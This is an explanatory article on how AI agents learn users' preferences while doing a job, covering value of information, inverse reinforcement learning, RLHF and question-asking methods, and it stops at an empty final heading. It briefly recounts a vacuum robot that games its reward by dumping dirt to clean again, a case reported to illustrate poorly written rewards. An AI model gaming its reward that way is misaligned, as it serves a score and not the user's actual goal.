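# Learning what people want while doing a job for them

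## Doing a job for someone whose preferences are not fully known

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a person by taking its own steps, such as searching a website, writing a file or paying for something. The person rarely tells it everything that matters to the result. They forget some details, think others are too obvious to mention, and sometimes have not decided what they want. So the agent has to find out what the person wants while doing the work, and time or attention spent on one often leaves less for the other. Decision theorists and control engineers studied versions of this problem decades before language models existed, and roboticists took it up later.

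A user's preferences are what the user wants from the outcome, including anything the request leaves unsaid. Elicitation is any step the agent takes to find them out. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the result depends on, as most requests do. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who types "book a flight to London" without mentioning a budget, a departure time or an acceptable number of stops. They point out that a more capable model would still lack these facts, because they have to come from outside the model.

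### A flight to book

In a simple version of that request, only two flights are on sale, an expensive one that leaves early and a cheap one that leaves late. The user cares about either leaving early or paying little. Booking the right flight is worth 10 to the user, and booking the wrong one is worth 2, since the user still gets to London.

The agent does not know the user's preferences, θ, so it gives a probability to each set of preferences the user might have. These probabilities are its belief, and its belief before any evidence is the prior. Here the prior is 0.7 for early and 0.3 for cheap, perhaps because other travellers on the route divide that way.

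| | User wants early (0.7) | User wants cheap (0.3) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the early flight | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Book the cheap flight | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |

The last column weights each result by its probability, which gives the early flight 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. An agent that has to act at once should book the early flight, although there is a 30% chance that this is the wrong choice.

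Suppose the agent can see that this user took the early flight on the last trip, when a similar pair was on offer. To update its belief with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the chance that a user with that preference would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. People do not always choose what suits them best, so the agent needs a model of their mistakes. A common one makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × worth), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.17 describes a user who picks the better flight four times in five. The score for the early hypothesis is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the score for the cheap one is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After rescaling, the agent is 90 percent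 sure that the user wants to leave early. If the user had taken the cheap flight last time, the scores would have been 0.14 and 0.24, and the agent would be 63 percent sure that the user prefers the cheap flight.

Real bookings involve more features. In the flight task that Dong and colleagues use, each flight has eight features, including price, stops and airline, and the agent sees five earlier choices by the same user. The agent's belief then has to cover many combinations of preferences, but the agent updates it by the same rule.

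### Where the evidence comes from and what it costs

The agent in the example learned by observing behaviour. It could also have asked the user a question, or made or drafted a booking and waited for a correction. A correction is anything the user says or does on seeing an action or a draft that is not what they wanted. Questions, corrections and observed behaviour are the three ways an agent learns about preferences on the job.

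*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all these kinds of evidence as choices that a person makes from a set of options, with the exponential formula above linking the choice to what the person wants. When a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, the options are explicit. When someone demonstrates a route, the options are all the routes they could have shown. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can conclude that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do next. Even a row of shoes lined up by the door is evidence, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. On this account, a user who cancels a draft booking shows the agent that they prefer no booking to that one, but reveals little about which flight to try instead.

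The weakness, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent often has to guess which options the user had. If the early flight had sold out last time, the user's choice of a cheap ticket isn't evidence that they prefer cheap tickets, and an agent that doesn't know about the sold-out flight will confidently update in the wrong direction. Asking the user to choose from listed options avoids this particular error.

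Each channel has drawbacks. The user has to think about a question and answer it, or read a draft closely enough to see what is wrong. Waiting for a reply also takes time, during which fares can rise. Learning by correction risks mistakes, which may be as minor as a deleted draft or as serious as a ticket that nobody will refund. The agent also uses computing time and pays fees for the models and tools it calls. Limits on computing shape the whole field, because exact updating over many possible preferences is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, so practical systems approximate it. Looking up past choices requires nothing from the user and takes little time, which makes it the least demanding channel in the flight example, but it is also the easiest to misread.

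### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can ask, "Would you rather leave early or pay less?" and the user will answer truthfully. Whether it should ask depends on the value of information: how much better the agent's choice is expected to turn out once it has the answer, before the cost of asking is subtracted. Write V(b) for the expected worth of the best action under belief b. For a question q,

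VoI(q) = (the average of V(belief after the answer), over the possible answers) − V(b)

where each possible answer counts in proportion to how likely the agent thinks it is. Acting now is worth 7.6. After a true answer the agent books the right flight whichever way the answer goes, and that is worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 2.4. Dong and colleagues state the rule that follows: subtract the cost of each candidate question from its value, ask the one with the highest positive remainder, and act as soon as none is left above zero. In the flight example any question that costs the user less than 2.4 is worth asking.

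The value of asking, 2.4, is the 0.3 chance that the agent's current guess is wrong multiplied by the 8 points lost when it is. A change in either number can change whether the agent should ask. If the wrong flight made the user miss a wedding and were worth −20, the same question would be worth 9. If the wrong flight were worth 9, the question would be worth only 0.3, and the agent might as well book without asking. The agent is equally unsure in all three cases, so uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when it should ask.

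Evidence from one channel, such as past behaviour, can raise or lower the value of another, such as asking the user. If the agent sees that the user took the early flight on the last trip, its guess is wrong only about one time in ten, and the value of the question drops to roughly 0.8. If the user took the cheap flight instead, the value rises to about 2.9, because the observation conflicts with the agent's prior and leaves it less sure.

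The agent can learn a good deal from an answer that is of no use to its decision. For example, it might ask whether the user has a meeting on the day of arrival. It expects a yes one time in three, which would raise the probability of "early" to 0.9; a no would lower it to 0.6. The agent books the early flight in both cases, so the expected worth stays at 7.6. The question still provides information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, whether or not that changes what it does.

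Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out this argument in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". He considered a firm preparing a sealed bid for a contract, unsure of its own costs and of the lowest competing bid. He used the same subtraction to calculate what the firm should pay to learn either figure before bidding: its expected profit with the knowledge minus its expected profit without it. The firm can work out that price before it learns the figure. An agent deciding whether to ask a question is in the same position, except that the burden of getting the information usually falls on the user.

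### Reward functions and how machines usually learn them

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve the user's preferences. The table above contains two, one in each column for what the user wants, and the agent doesn't know which one applies. For most tasks, nobody can write the rule down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how much weight each good quality of a drive should get. Simple rules can also reward the wrong behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

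Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions, assumes they are good or nearly good for that person's purposes, and looks for the reward function they serve. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out methods for this and identifies the central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A user who always takes the 7 a.m. flight may like mornings, or the airline, or the airport it leaves from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the method is also limited because the learner only watches, and the person is assumed to be doing the task efficiently for themselves. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, point out where the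 spare coffee is, and let the robot ask about the buttons and try making a cup, even an undrinkable one, but the standard form of the method doesn't allow for any of this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned language models into usable assistants. People choose the better of two responses, over many pairs. Developers fit a reward function to these choices, typically with the exponential formula above applied to two options, and then train the model to produce responses that the function scores highly. The raters are usually not the people who will later use the model, so it learns something closer to what raters tend to like than to what this user wants from this flight. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adds that training for highly rated single responses discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. This is plausible, because a question can look worse to a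 rater than a confident answer that happens to guess right. The argument applies to training that scores one reply at a time. Scoring the whole conversation could give credit to a question that led to a better booking.

In their standard forms, RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both gather preference data separately from the job the user now wants done. RLHF collects comparisons before the user arrives. Apprenticeship learning, a common use of inverse reinforcement learning, has a learning phase in which the person demonstrates, followed by a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that during deployment the robot gets no more observations of its reward and can only act on its best estimate.

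### Acting and learning at the same time

Control engineers had posed the combined problem much earlier. *Dual control theory. I*, by the Soviet engineer Feldbaum (1960), introduced the idea of a controller whose actions have two functions, and his *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described it as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state. A pilot does something similar when nudging an unfamiliar aircraft's stick to feel how it responds while keeping it on course. *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control* (Santamaría and Ram, 1997) summarises the conflict Feldbaum saw between the two functions. A controller that hurries too much acts without enough evidence, but one that is too cautious gathers information for so long that it can no longer do the task as required.

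Many systems learn from past observations, but dual control also takes future observations into account, so an action can be worth taking partly for what it will reveal (*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured this benefit in simulations. Their controller had two moves in which to hold a drifting quantity near zero. The strength of its input's effect on that quantity was uncertain, and in some cases so was the direction. In one of the seven cases they simulated, the initial estimate of the input's effect was zero. Four of the five rules they compared then applied no input, so they learned nothing about its effect, and their average loss was 24.1. The rule that counted the value of later measurements applied a large input on the first move, learned from the response, and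 reduced the average loss to 18.7. The best possible first move gave 17.6.

In the other six cases, however, caution mattered more than probing, and a rule that made no plans to learn did better than Bar-Shalom and Tse's own rule every time. They attribute this partly to the short horizon, which left only one move in which to use anything learned, and partly to accidental learning, since ordinary inputs revealed the system's response anyway. Both reasons also apply to an agent working for a user. A true answer about flights is worth 2.4 for one trip, but 24 if the same preference governs ten trips and the agent would learn nothing otherwise. An agent that books without asking may soon hear that the ticket was too expensive.

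People who design agents hold five main views on how an agent should act when it doesn't fully know the user's preferences. Some would settle the preferences before the work starts, so that the agent acts on a known goal. Others would start work early and let the user correct the results. A third group would have the agent ask questions during the job, but only when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, and some recent systems have a language model estimate this. A fourth group would plan the learning and the work as a single problem, as in an assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent act together for a reward that only the person knows at the start. A fifth group doubts that the user starts with a finished goal, and would have the user and agent work it out in dialogue.

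They disagree on four points: how much a question burdens the user and whether that depends on when the agent asks it; whether current agents can tell when they need to ask; how far an agent can rely on people's answers; and whether an agent that learns on the job gains by steering the user's answers or by ignoring them.

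## Settling preferences before the work starts

An agent that settles preferences first would interview the user about the trip and start booking only once it could write down what they want. Apprenticeship learning follows the same order, but the agent learns from demonstrations instead of answers.

Settling preferences first saves the user time, because they can answer one set of questions and leave instead of staying available while the agent works. It also lets the agent make its whole plan knowing what the user wants. If the agent instead books an early flight and a hotel to suit it, then learns that the user wanted a cheaper flight, it has to redo both bookings. And if it pays for nothing until the user has confirmed their preferences, it won't buy a non-refundable ticket based on a guess.

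Information about the goal can be nearly useless if it arrives late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions with one piece missing, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that lacked part of the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents with complete instructions. Supplying the missing part 10% of the way through raised success to 78%. Supplying it at 30% raised success to only 50%, and from 70% onwards it made no difference. The drop is steep, although the samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of missing information.

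The user can also read a written specification and correct it before the agent uses it. CLIPR, a method from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), uses a language model to question the user until the model judges that it has enough information. The model then turns the answers into a numbered list of rules. One user said that drinks should always be cold, plain or lightly sweet, and healthier when possible. The agent applies the rules to later decisions, so one interview can be used for many jobs.

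But an interview may make people less careful when they check the result. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, planted mistakes in an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the other group, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, against 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, against 39%. They accepted 60% of the mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about and 43% of those on other topics. Each faulty recommendation respected the preferences the person had just given but broke a requirement from the original request, such as a one-week deadline. People who agree a specification early therefore still need to check the work against it.

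### Asking by comparison

Roboticists automated this kind of interview using comparisons. In active reward learning, a robot generates two possible trajectories and asks a person which is better. It updates its belief over reward functions after each answer and chooses the next pair based on all the answers so far. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the leading method picks the comparison with the greatest information gain. That method is myopic, meaning it looks only one step ahead.

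The person has to wait while the system computes the best pair. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore generates several comparisons at once. This shortens the wait, but the person may have to answer more questions, because the system chooses each batch without knowing the answers to any question in it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the person to compare reward functions instead of trajectories. In all these designs, the person can only choose among the options offered. Someone who dislikes changing planes cannot say so until the system happens to show a pair that differs in that respect.

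### Interviewing in words

Generative active task elicitation (GATE) lets a language model write the questions and lets the user answer in their own words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, express its aim as making this sum as small as possible, on average over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

f stands for the user's judgements, s for the specification that the interview produces, and f̂(s) for the model's predictions of those judgements once it has read s. C is the effort the user spends, which could be measured in words typed. A is the distance between the predictions and the user's judgements. The weights α and β set how much effort a given gain in agreement is worth. The weighted sum resembles the value of a question minus its burden on the user, but it scores predictions regardless of what the agent will do with them. GATE doesn't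 calculate this sum, because its experiments fix effort at five minutes and only agreement varies.

In each round of the interview, GPT-4 receives a description of the subject and the conversation so far, with an instruction to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. The user replies, the exchange is added to the transcript, and the rounds continue until time runs out. The transcript then serves as the specification, which GPT-4 reads alongside a new case to estimate the probability that this user would say yes.

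Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the user to judge, such as an article headline. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health. Or it could ask an open-ended question, such as what hobbies the user has and why they appeal. An early version allowed free conversation, but the model tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task.

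Their experiment had 388 participants, of whom 241 took one of these interviews. It covered three domains where no single answer is right for everyone:

- which of 16 online articles the person would like to read;
- in which of 28 situations stealing a loaf of bread would be morally acceptable;
- which of 54 strings of text look like valid email addresses.

For comparison, other participants spent the five minutes writing a description of their preferences. In the articles domain, two more groups labelled real examples, either drawn at random or picked for variety. Li, Tamkin and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. Their main score measured both how accurately the model predicted each person's judgements and how quickly it reached that accuracy.

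Open-ended questions beat every alternative on articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions on the moral question. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Much of the advantage was speed, since the differences were smaller and not always statistically significant after the full five minutes. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a later model, GPT-4o, make the predictions from the same transcripts, open-ended questions still did best on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

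The people who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. These results favour interviews over written instructions. They also suggest that people discover some of their preferences only when they see real cases, so a method that settles everything in advance may miss them.

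A poor interviewer can also waste people's time. One participant, interviewed by an openly available model called Mixtral, mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten turns later, the model was still on the subject. When the participant asked to talk about running, the model asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

### The price of a complete questionnaire

A user can reasonably spend five minutes answering questions for a news recommender that will run for months, but a long interview before a single job can easily take more time than it saves.

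Suppose a job has 20 dimensions on which users might differ, such as airline, seat and luggage for a flight, and this user cares about 3 of them. Each question adds 0.2 to the user's loss, and each wrong guess on a dimension that matters adds 1. The agent guesses right half the time, so if it asks nothing, the expected loss is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Asking about all 20 dimensions avoids that loss but adds 4.0, which leaves the user 2.5 worse off than if the agent had guessed. Asking about only the 3 that matter avoids the same loss and adds 0.6, which leaves the user 0.9 better off.

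But the agent doesn't know which 3 dimensions matter. A question about a randomly chosen dimension has a 3 in 20 chance of being useful and saves 0.5 when it is, so its expected saving is 0.075, well below the penalty for asking. A question is worth asking only if the agent is at least 40 percent sure that the dimension matters to this user.

If each wrong guess lost 3 instead of 1, guessing would lose 4.5 on average, and the full questionnaire, at 4.0, would be the better choice. Settling everything first looks best when mistakes are serious or permanent. An open-ended question can also be worth asking, even when a wrong guess loses only 1. If "what matters most to you about this trip?" drew out all 3 preferences at once, the user could put up to 1.5 of effort into answering it, more than seven times the effort of an ordinary question, and do no worse than by letting the assistant guess.

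### Short interviews that make things worse

Telling language models to ask about preferences isn't enough to make them do it well. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 10 sets of questions, from competition mathematics to social situations. A language model played a user with hidden preferences about how answers should be written, such as how much jargon or reassurance they should contain. This simulated user answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

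Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after an interview of up to five turns, and with the full list of preferences in front of it. A separate language model scored how well each answer suited the user, with more weight on the preferences that mattered more. The benefit of the interview is then

100 × (score after interview − score with no information) ÷ (score with full list − score with no information)

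so that 0 means the interview achieved nothing and 100 means it did as well as knowing everything. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set, or 29.0%, the result was below zero. The models had personalised their answers and ended up further from what the user wanted than a generic answer would have been. Each of those results is an average over many conversations, so the 29.0% isn't the share of individual interviews that failed.

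The models could take up to five turns but asked only 1.42 questions on average according to the paper's introduction, or 1.48 according to its results. Asking more questions correlated with better-suited answers (0.445), which suggests that the models stopped too soon. But when Li, Bose and colleagues forced the models to ask 2, 4 or 8 questions, the extra questions helped on social and commonsense problems and hurt on mathematics and science.

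Personalising also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% with no information to 60.1% after an interview. Accuracy fell to 61.8% even when the models received the preferences in full, so about two-thirds of the loss came from having to satisfy the preferences and the rest from the interview.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the preferences concerned style of explanation, so the figures may not carry over to a current agent booking a flight. At least one newer model also stopped asking questions early. *Beyond expert users* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which GPT-5.2 asked one round of questions about a film, was told that the user was flexible on most other points, and proposed to move on with several of them still open. A user who answers "flexible" may not mind, or may not have formed a preference yet.

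### Using what other people wanted

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, studied how to choose the right few questions to ask a user the system has never met. In their version of the PrefDisco tasks, each problem has 20 to 30 possible preference dimensions, and a user cares about two to four of them. In their example, two people ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and must avoid ibuprofen, though she may not know it, and the other is a runner with a race tomorrow who wants ibuprofen.

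The Pep method uses complete preference profiles from earlier users to learn which preferences tend to go together. It summarises each person as a short list of numbers from which it can predict all of their preferences. For a new user, it starts with a prior based on the earlier users, asks the question with the greatest information gain about the new user's numbers, and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the answer.

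In one example from Bose and colleagues, two simulated users with opposite tastes ask why someone might walk to work. Pep first asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who does about humour and the user who doesn't about formal definitions. Within five questions, it finds all three of each user's preferences. A language model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's. With the values from the 20-dimension example, asking five questions subtracts 1.0 from the benefit to the user, so Pep's questions would produce a net gain of 0.5 for each user, while the other model's would produce a net loss of 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

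Across four sets of problems, Pep achieved 77 to 87% of the improvement that full knowledge of the user would bring, and the reinforcement-learning model achieved 55 to 76%. Asking no questions and assuming that every user has average preferences achieved 72 to 82%. Most of Pep's benefit therefore came from the record of what other people wanted, and its five questions added only four to six percentage points.

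Questions are less valuable when the agent can guess well, as in the flight example. If the agent in the 20-dimension example guessed right four times in five instead of half the time, guessing would lose only 0.6, and asking about exactly the right three dimensions would only break even. But guesses based on averages work poorly for people who differ from the average, such as the pregnant woman with a headache. Pep might not ask about pregnancy, since it ranks questions by information gain and not by how serious a mistake would be.

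Bose and colleagues tested Pep only on simulated users. Pep also needs a ready-made list of dimensions and complete profiles from earlier users. A company with a popular booking service might have both, but an agent doing an unusual job would not.

### Questions that a user can answer

Programming tasks allow a more direct comparison, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had a language model rewrite real reports of software problems, leaving out some of the information. On 700 of these reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the complete versions to 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

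They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, contributed most (0.183), followed by guidance on how to implement the fix (0.098) and a description of the correct behaviour (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so they treat this order as a tendency. They also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but this is doubtful because their text and table disagree. In the text, the correct behaviour is missing from 65% of poorly specified reports, but the table gives that figure for error details, which would make the most important information also the most commonly missing.

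A question about important information can still fail because the user has no way of knowing the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy and send (the error message), a specific fact (which version of Python), a small example, or the result of running a given command. Questions about how a program works internally usually failed.

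They used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only asks questions. Training rewarded questions that fit the particular problem, that the user could answer, that sought the information that contributed most to success, and that didn't ask for facts already in the report. They tested it on 250 problems. CLARITI asked all its questions in one batch before a separate coding agent started the repairs.

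| Who asked the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so their success rates were about equal. The main difference is that CLARITI asked about two fewer questions per problem. Asking one batch of three questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. The full version could still improve, since only about 37% of its questions were answerable by their measure.

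### What only the work reveals

The main objection to settling preferences first is that the work often shows which questions matter. An agent might ask about stops and airlines before it searches, then find that the only two flights on sale are direct and with the same airline. Or the search might turn up a cheap fare that involves a night in an airport, which the user would never have thought to rule out.

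The experiment with CLARITI couldn't test this, because each gap came from deleting information from the report, so an answer existed before the work began. In practice, a programmer might discover halfway through a repair that other parts of the program rely on the faulty behaviour. This raises a new question, which the person who reported the fault may never have considered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues do note that CLARITI struggles when spotting a gap takes a deep understanding of the code, which an agent would normally get by working on it.

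Defenders of asking first can reply that a good questioner anticipates many of these discoveries. Jobs of the same kind raise the same questions, and both Pep and CLARITI make use of this. GATE's invented examples can also show the user a difficult case before the agent meets a real one; the overnight fare could be such an example. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to ask broad questions first and detailed ones later, so that early answers can guide later questions.

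An agent can also do some research before it asks questions. Searching for fares or reading the code commits the user to nothing, and the agent could then ask everything at once before it buys a ticket or changes a file. This still interrupts the user only once and protects against irreversible mistakes, but it uses some computing time and delays the questions. It works less well when the agent can learn what matters only by doing part of the job, or when the job is so unusual that nobody has a record of what earlier users cared about.

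## Starting work and learning from corrections

An agent can also start work on its best guess and let the user correct the result. If the user asks for a flight, for example, the agent books the early one, tells the user, and changes the booking if they object. People often find it easier to react to a draft than to describe what they want, and in the GATE experiment, people who wrote descriptions left out more than they realised. The user also spends time on a correction only when the agent guessed wrong, but spends time on a question either way.

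Guesses may be right most of the time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. If every approval reflected real agreement, all of those requests interrupted the user unnecessarily. But some approvals probably didn't reflect agreement, because people tire of frequent requests. Anthropic gave this fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode that relies less on the user's approval.

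### The price of a wrong guess

Suppose the right flight is worth 10 to the user, and the early flight is right with probability 0.7. If the agent books the early flight and it is wrong, the agent can exchange the ticket, but the fee and trouble subtract 3, leaving 7. Booking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1. If a question subtracts 1, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should book first.

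If the ticket is non-refundable and the wrong flight makes the user miss a wedding, a wrong booking is worth −20. Acting first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and asking is still worth 9.0.

Both options start from the 10 points of the right flight, so the agent only has to compare what each one is expected to subtract. It should act first when

p × r < c

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, r is the cost of repairing the mistake (or of living with it, if nobody can repair it), and c is the cost of asking. For the exchangeable ticket, p × r is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, just below 1. For the non-refundable one it is 0.3 × 30 = 9. At these prices, an agent can afford to be wrong one time in three when a mistake loses 3, but only one time in thirty when it loses 30.

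An agent can often reduce r by reserving a seat with free cancellation, leaving an email in the drafts folder, or editing a copy of a file. Delay increases r, as with the hotel booked to suit the wrong flight.

The rule also depends on the user noticing the mistake. If the user notices with probability d, and an unnoticed mistake loses L, the expected loss from acting becomes p × (d × r + (1 − d) × L). With the exchangeable ticket, L is 8, because the user takes a flight worth 2. Acting first is then better than asking only if the user catches more than 93% of wrong bookings. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even the more careful group accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged. If users missed wrong bookings at that rate, the expected loss from acting would be about 1.5, so the agent should ask first. Users who notice a mistake may still not give the agent the information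 it needs to fix it.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

In his 1999 paper "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces", Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, added the option of doing nothing. His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and could add meetings mentioned there to a calendar. For each message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user, and going ahead.

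The comparison produces two thresholds. Suppose adding an appointment the user wants is worth 10, adding one they don't want is worth −10, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 2. The agent should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and add the appointment if it is above 80%. If an unwanted appointment were worth −30, perhaps because it sent invitations to colleagues, the upper threshold would rise to 93%. If it were worth −2, the same as a question, asking would never be the best choice.

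Most of Horvitz's other principles reduce the harm from wrong guesses. The user should be able to start and stop the service easily and refine what it produces. The system should consider the user's attention when deciding when to step in, and it should keep learning from what the user does. When unsure, it should do less and do that correctly. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the relevant week and leave the rest to the user.

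### Learning from a push

When a user corrects a booking, the agent can fix that trip, but it has to work out which preference led to the correction if it is to help with the next one.

Robots used to treat a person's push as a disturbance and return to their original path afterwards. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about hidden preferences instead. Their robot scores a path by its features, such as how high the arm travels, and θ holds the weight of each feature. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path that the push implies and adjusts its estimate of θ:

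new θ = old θ + α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

α sets how far one push can move the estimate. If a person presses the arm towards the table, the pushed path is lower than the planned one, so the weight on height falls. The robot then plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, and the arm stays low after the person lets go. In a user study, learning from pushes improved the robot's performance and reduced the effort people had to make.

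A push can change more than the person intended. Someone lowering the arm might also tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot would learn that the person wants the cup tilted. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reduced this unintended learning by letting each correction change only one weight. This works when people correct one thing at a time, but slows learning when they mean to change two. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) addresses how to combine pushes with other evidence. Earlier systems that combined them needed either advance knowledge of the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path, and both are awkward to use while someone is holding the arm.

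### Learning from edits

Someone who rewrites an assistant's draft also shows what was wrong with it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) present CIPHER, a method that turns edits into written notes about the user's preferences. If a user changes a summary of an encyclopedia article into bullet points, a language model compares the two versions and notes a preference for bullet points. For the next document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their notes, and tells the model to follow the merged note. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER keeps that note. The user can read and correct the notes, and the language model needs no retraining.

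In the tests, GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document. News summaries had to suit young children, for instance, and film review summaries had to be written as questions and answers. The agent was not told which kind of document it had. Gao and colleagues counted the words and word fragments that the simulated user added, deleted or replaced across 200 documents.

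| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Preferences known from the start | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER achieved 78% of the possible reduction in user editing on emails but only 37% on summaries. Learning one preference for all documents made summaries worse than learning nothing, because the agent applied a lesson from one kind of document to all the others. A flight-booking agent could make the same mistake if it concluded from one business trip that its user always wants to leave early.

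Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries to fit assigned preferences. These people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with full knowledge of the preferences. The test was small, and the participants weren't editing for their own purposes. Gao and colleagues suggest that users find editing more convenient than rewording their requests, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

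Real users may also stop editing once a draft is good enough. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who fix only some of the faults in each draft. It points out that an edited draft can serve as a text to imitate, evidence that the new version is better than the old one, or a measure of how much work the agent caused. If the user fixed only the length, an agent that imitates the edited draft also copies every fault the user left in, but the edited draft is still better than the original.

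On summaries, drafts from a model with no training needed 0.94 edits per word or punctuation mark. Training it to imitate complete edits reduced this to 0.54, but training it to imitate partial edits left it at 0.93. Training on comparisons did better than imitation when edits were partial (0.83), but worse than no training when they were complete (1.08). Training with both methods gave 0.36 with partial edits and 0.21 with complete ones. On emails, comparisons alone did slightly better than both methods together when edits were complete, and much better when they were partial (0.34 against 0.49). An agent that treats every unedited sentence as approved will therefore learn the wrong preferences from a user who is too busy to fix everything.

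Some edits reveal no lasting preference. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that contacts people to arrange events and records its user's changes. It notes the change of style when the user replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks", but ignores a corrected date because that concerns only one email. Changes to its plans are harder to interpret. A user who removes two names from a list and keeps two faculty members may want only faculty, or may have already spoken to the other two.

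### Helping without guessing the goal

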